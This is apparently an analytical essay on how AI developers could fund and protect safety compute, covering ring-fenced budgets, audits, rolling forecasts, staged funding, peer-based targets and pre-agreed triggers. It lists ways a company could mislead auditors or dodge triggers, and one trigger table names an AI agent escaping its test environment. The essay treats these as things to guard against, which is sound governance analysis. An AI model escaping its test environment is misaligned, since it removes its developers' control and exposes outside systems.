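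For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a testing budget that the head of research or product can't reduce. The developer can still charge the cost of pre-release tests to the launch, as long as the people running the launch don't decide how much testing to buy. The board's recommendation also covered more than money. An independent budget lets a team find problems, but the team also needs some authority over the release to act on them.

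An accident report can't show that separate funding would have saved the crew. Central funding also has a weakness, because the leaders who control the money may want to meet a deadline too. The investigation board traced some of the schedule pressure to NASA headquarters, which wanted to complete a stage of the International Space Station by a fixed date. The chief executive of an AI company may want a launch as much as anyone, so it makes sense to require the board of directors' approval for large cuts to the safety budget.

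Whether directors would resist such a cut depends on who appoints them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a public share offering, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. The founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust seems to serve good governance more than AI safety. Electing directors also doesn't ensure that they check a quarterly compute budget, so the company would still need a rule that sends certain cuts to them, such as any cut of more than a tenth of the safety budget.

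### What a ring-fence costs

Chips that a safety team isn't using still cost money. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini. If it had reserved 5% of that for safety research and a tenth of the reserved chips had stood idle, it would have wasted about $28 million that quarter. Turning chips off wouldn't save much, because the company has committed to spending $542–567 billion on compute and infrastructure, under contracts lasting up to 20 years.

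Lending out unused chips avoids most of this waste. Some remains because borrowers' work is interrupted when the safety team wants its chips back, and because some chips have to stay free for urgent requests. Fixed partitions are riskier. Gan points out that in the same filing, Anthropic warns that it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that no longer suits its needs if they change. A safety team with its own cluster could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

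Guaranteed compute can also keep weak projects going. If an interpretability team has its own 20 units for two years, its leader has little reason to admit in the sixth month that the approach isn't working. Developers can solve this by guaranteeing the total for long-term research rather than each project's share. The team can then stop the project and use the remaining units for a better one without losing them to another part of the company.

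Separation may cut safety staff off from the people and models they need to study. Researchers who work alongside capability teams hear about a new training method earlier and can test it before it is in every model, but they are also easier to reassign when a launch falls behind. When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, it said it had moved the researchers into its broader research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

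A developer can protect safety compute without separating safety researchers from the capability team. The researchers can sit with that team and use the same software and models, as long as their chip-hours come from a budget that the capability team's manager doesn't control. The manager also shouldn't be able to reassign the researchers' time. Otherwise, the manager could move them to a product launch, leaving the safety compute without the people who know how to use it.

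The last drawback of ring-fencing is that other teams may treat the ring-fenced amount as all the safety work the company needs to do. A product manager may refuse to spend any of the product budget on a safeguard and tell the safety team to pay for it. The safety team's budget is then protected, but the company's total safety spending falls. Reporting that total would reveal the fall, provided the company also reports the protected research separately.

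### Checks from outside

Outsiders need reliable figures to tell whether a company has kept its promise. The regular audited disclosures that Lifland proposes would have settled much of the argument over Superalignment if OpenAI had also said what counted towards the 20%.

A company could also try to mislead the auditors without relabelling its capability research. The developer that uses 30 of its 500 units of research compute for safety, a 6% share, could report 7.5% by leaving out a data centre that provides 100 units of capability research. It could also schedule its safety experiments for the weeks that the auditors examine, or run them on old chips and count each hour as equal to an hour on a new one.

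Auditors have a good chance of finding a missing data centre, because purchases of chips and electricity are invoiced. Cloud providers can also see whether a job is training a model or running one, as Gan notes, citing work by Heim and colleagues. That helps separate research from customer use, but not safety research from capability research, since both involve training and running models. To check whether research jobs are labelled correctly, an auditor would have to look at a sample of them and talk to the people who ran them.

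Supporters of verified disclosures hope to keep the error to roughly 6%, but how much that matters depends on whether it means 6% of total compute or 6% of the safety figure. If a developer has 1,000 units of compute and budgets 30 for safety research, an error of 6% of total compute would be 60 units, twice the safety budget. Auditors could still check a cap on capability research, but they couldn't tell whether the safety team had received its 30 units. An error of 6% of the safety figure would be less than 2 units, so the audit would be accurate enough for almost any purpose.

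Even a perfect log of completed jobs wouldn't show which experiments leadership refused to run. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, could ask about refused requests and compare January's plan with what the safety teams received by June. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will take other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that such access is possible, but also that the company can redact much of the evidence before publication. An access agreement should therefore allow the evaluators to publish a few basic facts, including how much the company promised its safety teams and how much it delivered.

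Employees are often the first to know when a company breaks a promise. Those who spoke to Kahn did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. At the time, departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would change the paperwork. NDTV reported that OpenAI later told the senators it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Without such assurances, a company could break its compute pledge and use employees' equity to keep them quiet about it.

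Some legal rules concern resources, though they don't set amounts. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks companies to have their management bodies oversee the resources for managing the most serious risks. These include staff, money, access to information and computing power, and their allocation must be appropriate to the risks. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A regulator could use this measure to ask why a safety team had lost half its compute, but would find it harder to prove that the remaining half was too little for the risks, since nobody has agreed on the right amount.

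California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, doesn't require a minimum safety budget either, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid materially false statements about whether they are following it. If a developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

A developer could use that rule to make its own promise harder to break by writing a quarterly schedule of safety compute into its framework, including the type of chip and the work that counts. Courts have not yet decided how the law applies to a spending promise, so the state might not be able to enforce one. The developer could still lower the amount, but it would have to announce and explain the cut, which is more than OpenAI had to do when it turned down the Superalignment team's requests.

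## Revising the budget as results come in

A ring-fence keeps compute in safety work, but researchers still need a way to move it between projects as results come in. Suppose a developer has guaranteed its safety researchers 12 units of compute a quarter, and in January they plan to use 4 on an interpretability method. In February, another company publishes a result that undercuts the method. The developer's process for revising its budget affects how easily the researchers can move those 4 units to a better safety project.

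### Four ways to revise

With an annual budget, leadership sets the figures once a year and changes them only when someone argues for an exception. This takes little time and gives teams a stable figure to plan around. But the researchers in the example would have to request an exception to move their 4 units, and might find it easier to keep using the weakened method until January.

A team using a rolling forecast updates it every month or quarter, adding a new period at the end as one expires. In October, an annual budget covers only the next three months, while a four-quarter rolling forecast still covers a year. Leadership still has to decide whether to move any compute, and the updates provide a regular occasion to do so.

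Continuous budgeting lets managers change plans and move resources whenever something unexpected happens. *"Continuous" budgeting* (Frow, Marginson and Ogden, 2010) describes an organisation that gave its managers this freedom but still held them strictly to their financial targets. Under such a system, the head of safety research could move the 4 units in the week the result appeared, but would still have to deliver what the team had agreed to deliver by December.

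Beyond Budgeting, a movement of practitioners and consultants, proposes abandoning the annual budget. The Swedish bank Handelsbanken did so in the 1970s, as Kihn recounts in *Budgeting changes and success* (2023). Companies that follow the movement tend to decentralise decisions, release resources without a fixed timetable and judge units by comparing them with others.

### One quarter of a rolling forecast

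Suppose the safety researchers have 12 units a quarter to divide among three projects. In January they forecast that a deception test will need 6, an interpretability project 4 and studies on small models 2. They also set a target of trying the deception test by December on 40 models that colleagues have trained to hide something.

At the end of March, the team compares its forecast with what happened. It used 11 units instead of 12 because an engineer who was due to start in February will now start in May. The team then also notes that the company has scheduled its next model for July, and that this model will take one and a half times as much compute to run.

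Next, the team redoes each project's forecast. The engineer's late arrival lowers the deception test's needs to 5 units for April–June. The new model raises them to 9 a quarter starting in July. By January, the team expects to be mostly writing up its results, which will take 3. The other two projects still need 4 and 2 units a quarter.

| Units of compute | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar |
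|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in January | 12 | 12 | 12 | – |
| Forecast made in March | 11 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Allocation before the review | 12 | 12 | 12 | – |
| Allocation after the review | 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 |

Leadership then adds 3 units for July–September because the model's date is firm. It leaves October–December at the promised 12 units until the June review, when engineers will have a better idea of what the new model costs to run. The team expects to need 15 units that quarter, so everyone has six months to deal with the gap.

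The target stays at 40 models. If leadership refuses the extra units in June, the team can do only two-thirds of the deception-test work it planned for October–December. The team and leadership should then agree on a lower target and record that the reason was a lack of compute, so that nobody later blames the team's effort.

If the allocation had followed the forecast automatically, the team would have gained 3 units by forecasting 15 and lost 3 by admitting that it needed only 9 in January–March. It would soon have stopped admitting when it needed less. If the target had followed the forecast too, the team could have excused any delay by forecasting it.

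Some companies already track targets and forecasts separately. The finance chief of a Finnish chemicals company told Kihn that every quarter the company plans the next year and a half, and that it tracks its original forecast for the year, its target and its latest forecast. The finance chief of an electronics company said a reward system would not work if the numbers for the next 12 months kept changing. Kihn also reviews a field study of two multinationals by Bourmistrov and Kaarbøe, which found that separating targets, forecasts and resource allocation helped managers make more forward-looking decisions.

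The team also has 1 unit to spare in April–June. *Burn It or Return It?* describes an experiment in which people could return what they didn't need. When they faced little uncertainty, this option led them to request more. Under higher uncertainty it no longer had that effect, and they returned more. This suggests that a developer should let teams return compute from research projects, where needs are hard to predict, but be more careful about allowing returns from routine tests.

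### What companies do and how well it works

Most companies that use rolling budgets keep their annual ones. Bhimani, Sivabalan and colleagues (2024) surveyed 380 firms in 2015 and 2016 for *Annual budgets and rolling budgets use in UK and Australian firms*. About 96% prepared an annual budget and 29% a rolling one, which they define as more detailed than a rolling forecast. Three-quarters of the firms using both considered them equally important. Only 6.8% of the firms contacted replied, so the exact percentages may not be representative.

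Rolling budgets seem to help most when conditions change a lot. In Haka and Krishnan's 2005 experiment, as Bhimani and colleagues summarise it, rolling budgets improved decisions and performance under high uncertainty and made less difference under low uncertainty. They were also more valuable for planning and control than for evaluating performance. But an experimenter has to choose the possible outcomes in advance, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary risk than about deep uncertainty.

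Surveys of how uncertainty affects companies' views of annual and flexible budgets contradict each other, even when the same researchers ran them. Ekholm and Wallin (2006), in *Flexible Budgeting under Uncertainty*, found that companies' views of flexible budgets varied with the uncertainty they faced, but their views of the annual budget did not. According to a later review of the field, the pair's 2011 article found that uncertainty made annual budgets seem less useful and had no significant link with views of flexible ones. Yet a project summary by Wallin and Ekholm, *Perceived Usefulness of Fixed and Flexible Budgets*, links uncertainty with a higher opinion of annual budgets and a lower opinion of flexible ones. It would be unwise to choose a budgeting process based on any of these findings.

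Frequent revision can also annoy the people who have to do it. Kihn followed 28 business units of large Finnish manufacturers from 2004 to 2016. The number using rolling budgets rose from three to nine, while the number that revised a budget during its period fell from ten to three. In 2016, units with revised budgets rated their budgeting about 1.5 points lower on a seven-point scale. With only three units in that group, one unhappy finance chief could account for much of the difference. But one interviewee gave a plausible reason for it, that revising a budget takes time away from achieving it.

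In the survey by Bhimani and colleagues, 69% of firms without a rolling budget said that one took too long to prepare and update. Firms that had one involved about 13 employees, who each spent an average of six days a quarter on it. If all eight members of a safety team did that, they would lose almost a tenth of their working time. It would be better for one person to prepare the forecast and ask the others only about large changes. The firms in the survey also reviewed only about half of their planning horizon each time, which seems sensible for research, where forecasts for the later part are mostly guesswork.

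*Budgeting in Times of Economic Crisis* (Becker, Mahlendorf and colleagues, 2015) used survey and archival data from the crisis that began in 2008 and found that budgets became more important for planning and allocating resources but less important for evaluating performance. The journal version (Mahlendorf, Thaten and colleagues, 2016) specifies that this happened in companies the crisis had hit harder. That makes sense, because a company short of money has to decide who gets it, and a target set before the crisis is a poor measure of how well anyone has worked since.

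An AI developer could likewise redo its forecast and allocation within days of a serious incident and suspend the old targets. It should agree on this procedure beforehand, since people rarely try new methods under pressure. Kranz (2025), a thesis on budgeting in crises including COVID-19, found that some managers had experimented with alternatives but most were hesitant, apparently because they lacked knowledge and experience.

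### Dropping the budget

Few companies want to give up budgets. In 2010, Libby and Lindsay published surveys of medium-sized and large North American organisations. About 80% of respondents used budgets for control, and 94% of those had no plans to abandon them. Almost half planned to change how they budgeted within two years, according to Kihn. The response rate in one of the surveys was only 1.5%, but Finnish, British and Australian figures also show that most companies keep their budgets.

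Companies that drop budgets sometimes bring them back. In a case study that Kihn reviews, Kaarbøe and colleagues examined three business units of a multinational that introduced Beyond Budgeting in every unit. One followed the new system as headquarters intended. The other two struggled to see its benefits, and one of them returned to traditional budgeting. At a multinational bank, a similar attempt stalled soon after it began. In other cases that Becker studied, companies reinstated their budgets after a change of managers or a crisis.

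Companies that did adopt Beyond Budgeting kept much of their control by other means. O'Grady and Akroyd found that an organisation can do without traditional budgets if its culture, administration, planning and rewards fit together. A 2021 survey of 80 organisations that had fully or partly adopted the approach found that they still struggled to rely less on a fixed annual budget for decisions and to coordinate long-term investment. The second problem would worry an AI developer, because its chip contracts run for years.

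A more basic objection for safety work is that a team without a budget has no set resources to protect from other uses. A developer could reasonably drop detailed budgets for individual safety projects, but it should keep an overall safety budget.

Lorain (2010), in *Should rolling forecasts replace budgets in uncertain environments?*, studied a small sample of Spanish companies and reached a similar compromise. Rolling forecasts were very useful for managing cash and making daily decisions, but they couldn't replace budgets for evaluating and motivating people. For safety research, a combination seems to fit better than any of the four methods alone. The team would have a guaranteed annual total, a quarterly forecast, and the freedom to move compute between projects at any time.

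### What a new forecast cannot tell

A rolling forecast helps with things that become clearer as they get closer, such as the price of a run on the next model or an engineer's start date, but it can't predict a discovery. Even for ordinary business figures, 79% of the rolling-budget users Bhimani and colleagues surveyed found it hard to predict the future across the whole horizon.

In research, a quarter without results may also say very little about whether a project will succeed. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its approach to detecting deception is sound. If it is sound, it has a 5% chance of producing a working test each quarter. If it isn't, it will never produce one. After n quarters without success, the chance that the approach is sound is

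0.95^n ÷ (0.95^n + 1)

After a year of failure, the chance that the approach is sound has fallen only from 50% to 45%, and after two years to 40%. For a team working on an easier problem, with a 50% chance of success each quarter if its approach is sound, that chance would fall to 6% after one year. A reviewer who treats a year of failure the same way in both cases will stop the harder project far too early, because 81% of sound approaches to the harder problem would still not have succeeded after a year.

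The reviewer can still learn from the reasons for failure. If three experiments failed because of a software fault, the approach is no less promising than before. If they failed because the model behaved in a way that the theory ruled out, a single failure might be enough to stop the project. At each quarterly review, the reviewer should therefore ask what the team has learned as well as whether it has succeeded.

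### How often to review

Short review cycles can push researchers towards safe projects. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, to support three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third project anyway, and later said that he would have lost his funding if it had not produced strong data in time. The data came in time, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

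Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, who tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), tested whether funding rules have such effects more generally by comparing NIH grantees with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. HHMI appointed people for five years, let them change direction and usually renewed their appointments at least once. If it ended an appointment, it kept paying for another two years while the researcher looked for other funding.

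HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared changes in the HHMI investigators' output over time with changes among NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those who most resembled the investigators. HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. Both increases in highly cited and poorly cited papers are what one would expect if the investigators were taking bigger risks.

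The blog Nintil calls the effect reported in the 2011 study perhaps too good to be true and doubts that the funding model would work beyond a narrow elite. HHMI also differs from the NIH in several other ways, including money, prestige, freedom and the quality of its feedback, so the comparison can't show how much the longer funding term contributed. Researchers at leading AI developers may well be a similar elite, but a five-year commitment in their field would outlast many generations of AI models.

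Safety teams still need just as much feedback. Manso's theory, which underlies the study, combines tolerance of early failure and rewards for long-term success with prompt feedback on the work. HHMI investigators presented their work at annual meetings and received detailed criticism. Their first review for renewal was fairly lenient, and the second depended much more on performance.

A developer can review projects often as long as it rarely threatens to end them. It might discuss long-term projects every quarter but decide only once a year whether to keep funding them. A team that loses its project could keep part of its compute for another quarter to finish useful experiments and plan new ones. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly faced a much harsher process, in which the company reassessed the team's compute allocation every quarter.

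The interval for routine work can be shorter. In the survey by Bhimani and colleagues, firms with rolling budgets were almost evenly split between monthly and quarterly periods. Monthly forecasts make sense for monitoring and pre-release tests, whose compute needs change with usage and launch dates.

### Funding research in stages

Staged funding lets a developer start a risky project without committing to all of it. Suppose a method for detecting deception has a 30% chance of working. A full experiment uses 40 units of compute and would show for certain whether the method works, and a working method is worth 100 units to the company. Funding the full experiment upfront would lose 10 units on average (0.3 × 100 − 40), so leadership would turn it down.

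A pilot costs only 4 units. It gives a good result for 80% of sound methods and for 20% of unsound ones, so the chance of a good result is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%

After a good result, the chance that the method is sound rises to 63% (0.24 ÷ 0.38), and the full experiment is worth an average of 23 units after its cost. After a bad result it falls to about 10%, and leadership should stop. Including the pilot, the average gain is

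0.24 × 100 − 0.38 × 40 − 4 = 4.8 units

The same project goes from an average loss of 10 units to an average gain of 4.8, because the company usually avoids paying for the full experiment when the method doesn't work. However, the company has a 6% chance of abandoning a method that would have worked.

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that a developer facing this kind of uncertainty should often start several approaches in parallel. Early work costs little compared with full development and makes the estimates much better, so it is better to choose between approaches after some of that work is done. Suppose the company has two methods that are equally likely to work, independently of each other, and needs only one to succeed.

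| Plan | Compute committed at the start | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full experiment on one method | 40 | −10 |
| Pilot of one method, then decide | 4 | 4.8 |
| Pilot of one method, then of the other if needed | 4 | 8.4 |
| Pilots of both methods at once | 8 | 7.5 |

Trying the methods in turn gives the highest gain, measured in compute, because the company can skip the second pilot if the first method works. But if each pilot takes three months, running both at once saves three months when the company needs the second method. Running both uses about 1 more unit of compute on average, which would be well worth it if a dangerous model were due within the year.

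This works only if the pilot is informative. If half of all unsound methods passed it instead of a fifth, the plan with one pilot would lose 3.6 units on average. Some safety methods may look good on a small model and fail on the largest one, or need a large model to work at all. A cheap pilot can't reveal either problem, so leadership has to fund a bigger one or accept the risk.

Parallel projects also need to rest on different assumptions. If Cammarata is right that neurons mostly don't mix unrelated concepts, two teams training different kinds of sparse autoencoder would both lose much of their purpose at the same time. Pairing one of them with a project that studies neurons directly would protect better against this.

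Staged funding can do the same harm as short reviews if leadership sets the wrong test. A pilot for a new method should only have to show that the central idea can work, even badly. If it has to beat an existing classifier that engineers have tuned for two years, only small improvements to existing methods will pass.

### Triggers

Some events should change the budget as soon as they occur, rather than at the next review. These events, called triggers, are observable and agreed on beforehand. They can raise safety spending or move it from one kind of work to another.

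| Event | Agreed sign | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes dangerous at hacking | It solves at least 40 of 50 set tasks | Testers get 15 more units over eight weeks, taken from capability research |
| An AI agent escapes its test environment | Confirmed access to any outside system | The project stops, and its engineers look for the cause |
| A safety method fails | It misses more than 5 of 20 planted problems in two separate trials | Its remaining compute moves to another safety project |

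In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced events like those in the first two rows, the Hugging Face breach and the early signs of hacking ability in Astra. Agreeing on a response in advance saves time and makes it harder to dismiss an event as unimportant when it happens. The response in the third row also protects the safety budget, because leadership might otherwise claim the compute freed when a method fails.

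A company can most easily argue that a trigger hasn't been met when it can choose how to measure the result. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra would have met an 80% trigger under the adapted test setup but not under the standard one, and a company in a hurry could have made a reasonable case for using the lower score. The agreement should specify the test setup and, for dangerous abilities, require the company to use the highest score anyone there has obtained.

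The company could also stay below the threshold by running the test several times and reporting only the lowest score. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of the 50 hacking tasks, it will solve fewer than 40 of them in 42% of runs. With three runs, the lowest score will be below 40 about 80% of the time. The testers should fix the number of runs beforehand and report every score.

Leadership can also postpone the test until after the launch, so that there is no score to act on. The agreement can address this by counting a missing result as positive after a certain date. Or leadership may accept that the trigger has fired but tell the safety team to find the 15 units in its own budget. The total then stays the same, and long-term research loses the compute. The agreement therefore has to specify where the compute for each trigger comes from.

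Redefining the event is harder to prevent, since some changes are justified. For example, when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, any budget trigger tied to that category would have disappeared too. A company could require that changes to a trigger apply only to models whose training hasn't started. It could then correct a bad threshold for future models, but not for a finished model that crosses it.

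No list of triggers will be complete, and the most important events may be missing from it, so reviewers should also check each quarter for events that deserved a trigger but didn't have one. Some triggers will fire for no good reason, so the extra compute should expire after a set period. Otherwise, leadership will resist agreeing to triggers.

When a trigger fires, the company should move the compute immediately and debate the decision afterwards. If leadership thinks the hacking score is a mistake, it can write down its reasons while the testers start work. If leadership turns out to be right after two weeks, the company will have used less than 4 of the 15 units on a false alarm. If the testers had to win the argument first, two weeks of debate could use up all their time before the launch.

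## Setting targets by comparison instead of forecast

In the rolling forecast above, the safety team planned to run its deception test on 40 models by December. If it manages only 25, leadership has to decide whether the team worked badly or the target was wrong. Nobody can forecast most research well enough to settle this, but leadership can look at how similar teams did under the same conditions. If four of them also reached about 60% of their targets because the new model was slow to run, 25 is an ordinary result. A target set by comparison with similar units is called a relative target.

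### How a comparison removes a shared shock

Suppose each team's result is the sum of three parts:

result = effort + shared shock + private noise

The shared shock affects every team equally, as when a new model costs more to run. Private noise affects only one team, as when its best engineer falls ill. Leadership can't forecast or observe either. The shared shock has a variance (a measure of spread around the average) of 9, and each team's private noise has a variance of 1. The shared shock and the teams' private noises are all independent of each other.

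If leadership judges a team by its result alone, the variance of the error is 9 + 1 = 10. If it subtracts the average result of four similar teams, the shared shock is in both figures and cancels out. Apart from differences in effort, only the team's own noise and the average noise of the other four remain:

1 + ¼ = 1.25

The typical error (the square root of the variance) falls from 3.2 points to 1.1. Even a single peer would reduce the variance to 2.

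This works only if the teams share the shock. If each team has its own separate shock, nothing cancels, and the comparison adds the other teams' luck to the team's own. With four peers, the variance is then 10 + 10/4 = 12.5, which is worse than no comparison. The table covers the cases in between. Judging the team alone gives a variance of 10 in every row.

| Correlation between the teams' shocks | Variance with four peers | Variance with one peer |
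|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 9.7 | 15.5 |
| 0 | 12.5 | 20 |

The comparison helps if the correlation is above 0.22 with four peers, or above 0.56 with one. Leadership can also give the peers less weight when they are a poor match. At a correlation of 0.22, subtracting half of their average instead of all of it lowers the variance from 10 to 9.

### The ratchet effect

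Many companies avoid forecasting by starting from a unit's own past results. In *Ratcheting and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2014) studied how a large European travel retailer set yearly revenue targets for 376 branches. Their working paper, *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (2013), covers 1,105 of these targets. A branch's next target rose by an extra 0.96 percentage points for each point by which it beat its current one, but dropped by only 0.33 points for each point by which it fell short.

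According to Aranda and colleagues, *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting* (Leone and Rock, 2002) found the same asymmetry at another company. Leone and Rock's model explained about 75% of the variation in budget changes, compared with 47% at the travel retailer, which seems to have relied less on past results. Managers at the company Leone and Rock studied also used their freedom over when to record income and costs to offset temporary changes in earnings. A safety team could similarly hold a finished result back until the next quarter.

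Raising targets after good results is called ratcheting. The ratchet effect occurs when people expect this and hold back. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, found that store managers who were ahead after three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Those who did were more likely to meet the next year's target.

The size of the effect is clearest at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, which Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) studied in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*. CCU sets each salesperson's monthly goal by adding 25% of last month's sales, 15% of sales two months ago, 10% of sales three months ago and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. Selling 20 extra crates in March therefore raises a salesperson's goals by 5 crates in April, 3 in May, 2 in June and 10 the next March, for a total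 of 20.

Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of CCU's sales units set goals as they liked, and some ratcheted much more than others. The company then moved everyone to the formula, which increased ratcheting for some salespeople and reduced it for others. Bojilov and colleagues found that reducing a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. They estimate that ending it completely would raise sales by 34–39%, but treat this as an upper limit, because no company can credibly promise to ignore what it has learned about its staff.

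They also found that salespeople slowed down as they approached their monthly goals. Daily sales were 12% lower once someone had reached 90% of the goal than when they were below 80%, and 27% lower once they had passed 120%. The 27% figure is harder to interpret because commission stops rising at 125% of the goal, which gives people another reason to slow down.

Other evidence suggests that senior managers respond differently. *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, also found that targets rose after good results. But managers who had done well considered their next target easier than the last one, so the higher target had not cancelled out their gains. The study also argues that earlier tests could detect a ratchet effect where there was none. The link between good results and seemingly easier targets was stronger where successful managers knew more than others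 about their future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible. The head of a safety team probably has that knowledge, but may have less reason to trust the company's commitments.

CCU's 19% is probably too high for an AI developer. In a laboratory experiment that Bojilov and colleagues cite, people held back only when there was little competition in the market, and CCU faces little competition for its workers. AI researchers can move to another company if their targets become unreasonable. Still, a safety team can be penalised for success. If it finishes 50 tests instead of 40, its next target may rise, and if it does so with fewer chips, its next budget may fall.

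### Using peers to set the next target

Directors at the travel retailer also compared each branch with others in its region. When Aranda and colleagues included this comparison, the effect of beating a target on the next target fell from 0.96 to 0.73. The next target rose by 0.51 points less for each percentage point that a branch's old target was above its peers' average result per employee.

Two branches might both beat their targets by 10%, one with an easy target set 20% below its peers' average result and the other with a hard target set 20% above. Before adjustments for general growth and other factors, the first branch's target rises by 17.5% (7.3 + 10.2) and the second's falls by 2.9% (7.3 − 10.2). A manager whose branch is already ahead of the others therefore has little reason to fear that another good year will raise the target. But Aranda and colleagues examined how directors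 set targets and did not test whether managers worked harder as a result. They also warn that the effect sizes apply only to this company.

In *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* (2018), Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues studied 354 units of a government agency that helps the long-term unemployed return to work. The agency had sorted the units into 12 peer groups, some much better matched than others. In well-matched groups, the agency based new targets more on peers' results and less on the unit's own, and managers had less incentive to hold back at the end of the year. In poorly matched groups, managers who met their targets early tended to slack off in the fourth quarter, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (2018).

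Even comparisons with good peers didn't help the agency predict the economy. Units spent less than expected in 2007, so the agency tightened their 2008 targets. By 2009 the recession had deepened and units were overspending, and the agency then loosened the targets for 2010. Using peers' results from last year can weaken the ratchet effect, but it can't remove the effect of a shock that arrives this year. To do that, leadership has to compare results from the same period, so a team won't know until December what counted as a good year and still needs a provisional figure to plan around.

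An AI developer could compare its safety spending with its own capability spending or with other developers' safety spending. It could also compare its safety teams with each other.

### Safety spending against capability spending

A developer could require 1 unit of safety research for every 10 units of capability research. Its job logs contain the necessary data, though outsiders have only the one week of figures that Anthropic published.

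With this rule, leadership doesn't have to forecast the company's total compute. The developer with 1,000 units uses 470 for capability research, so it would give 47 to safety research. If chips arrive late and capability research gets only 376 units, safety research gets 37.6. If capability research doubles, so does safety research, whereas a fixed pledge would shrink as a share of compute. Anyone who wants 50 more units for capability research can also see that they have to find 5 more for safety.

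But many shocks affect only one side. Suppose engineers learn to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and the company gives the savings to customers. Capability research falls to 235 units, and the rule cuts safety research to 23.5 although the model is no less dangerous. The opposite problem occurs when a safety method fails and researchers have to start again. They need more compute, but the rule provides no increase because capability spending hasn't changed. A minimum safety budget would prevent the first problem, and a reserve would help with the second.

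The developer could also easily meet the rule by relabelling capability research as safety research. It currently uses 30 units for safety research, well short of the 47 required. If it relabelled 15.5 of the 45 units it uses to train models to follow instructions, it would meet the rule with 45.5 units of safety research and 454.5 of capability research. Each relabelled unit adds to the safety total and also reduces the capability total it is compared with.

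Narrower comparisons are harder to manipulate. Leadership can check how long safety and capability researchers wait for chips, how old those chips are, and how much each group uses AI agents. If safety jobs wait nine hours and similar capability jobs wait two, leadership can see the problem without a forecast. Under such a rule, the Superalignment researchers who reportedly got the oldest cluster would have had clear grounds for complaint, however the 20% pledge was interpreted.

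### Safety spending against other developers

A developer could also aim to spend at least as large a share on safety as its competitors do. This would help most with shocks to the whole industry. If a new kind of attack forced its competitors to spend more on safeguards, a developer that had not raised its own spending would stand out, even though nobody had predicted the attack.

Setting targets by comparison is mostly hypothetical at present, because there are no regular, comparable figures. Even with audited data, it would be difficult because there are only a few leading developers and their safety needs differ. One may serve hundreds of millions of customers while another mostly does research. A company that releases its model weights can't monitor everyone who uses the model, so it may need more testing before release and less monitoring afterwards. The table of variances shows that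 using one poorly matched company as a comparison can be worse than making no comparison at all.

How a company uses the average also matters. Imagine five developers that spend 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 8% of their research compute on safety. If each one sets next year's share equal to the average of the other four, the company at 8% drops to 3%. After a few years, all five are close to 4%, the average they started with. If they instead agree to raise their shares to match the average of the others but never to cut them, they all rise towards 8%. A comparison should therefore set a minimum and give no company a reason to reduce its share.

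Neither rule shows whether 4% or 8% is enough. If all five companies had started at 1%, both rules would have kept them there, and each could truthfully have said it matched the industry average. Competitors are also likely to make the same mistakes, since they hire from the same pool of people, read the same research and face the same pressure to launch.

Aranda and colleagues note that regulators already use averages to control costs. A government may pay hospitals the average cost of a procedure in a reference group, so an efficient hospital gains money and an expensive one loses it. A similar rule for safety spending would reward the wrong companies, because a developer that spends little may be efficient or may have skipped the work.

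Comparisons could also make competition fiercer. *Relative Performance Evaluation and Competitive Aggressiveness* found that managers took more frequent and more complex competitive actions when their companies had chosen each other as peers in incentive plans. An AI company that paid its executives for outperforming a particular rival might therefore encourage them to launch sooner. Comparing only safety shares seems less risky, though the study did not test this. *Relative Target Setting and Cooperation* (Holzhacker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) mentions that antitrust law limits cooperation between competing companies. Published figures would therefore be a safer basis for comparison than private agreements.

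### One safety team against another

Comparing safety teams within a company requires the least new data, because the developer already knows what each team requested, what it used and when it finished. The teams also face many of the same shocks, including chip failures, hiring freezes and delayed models.

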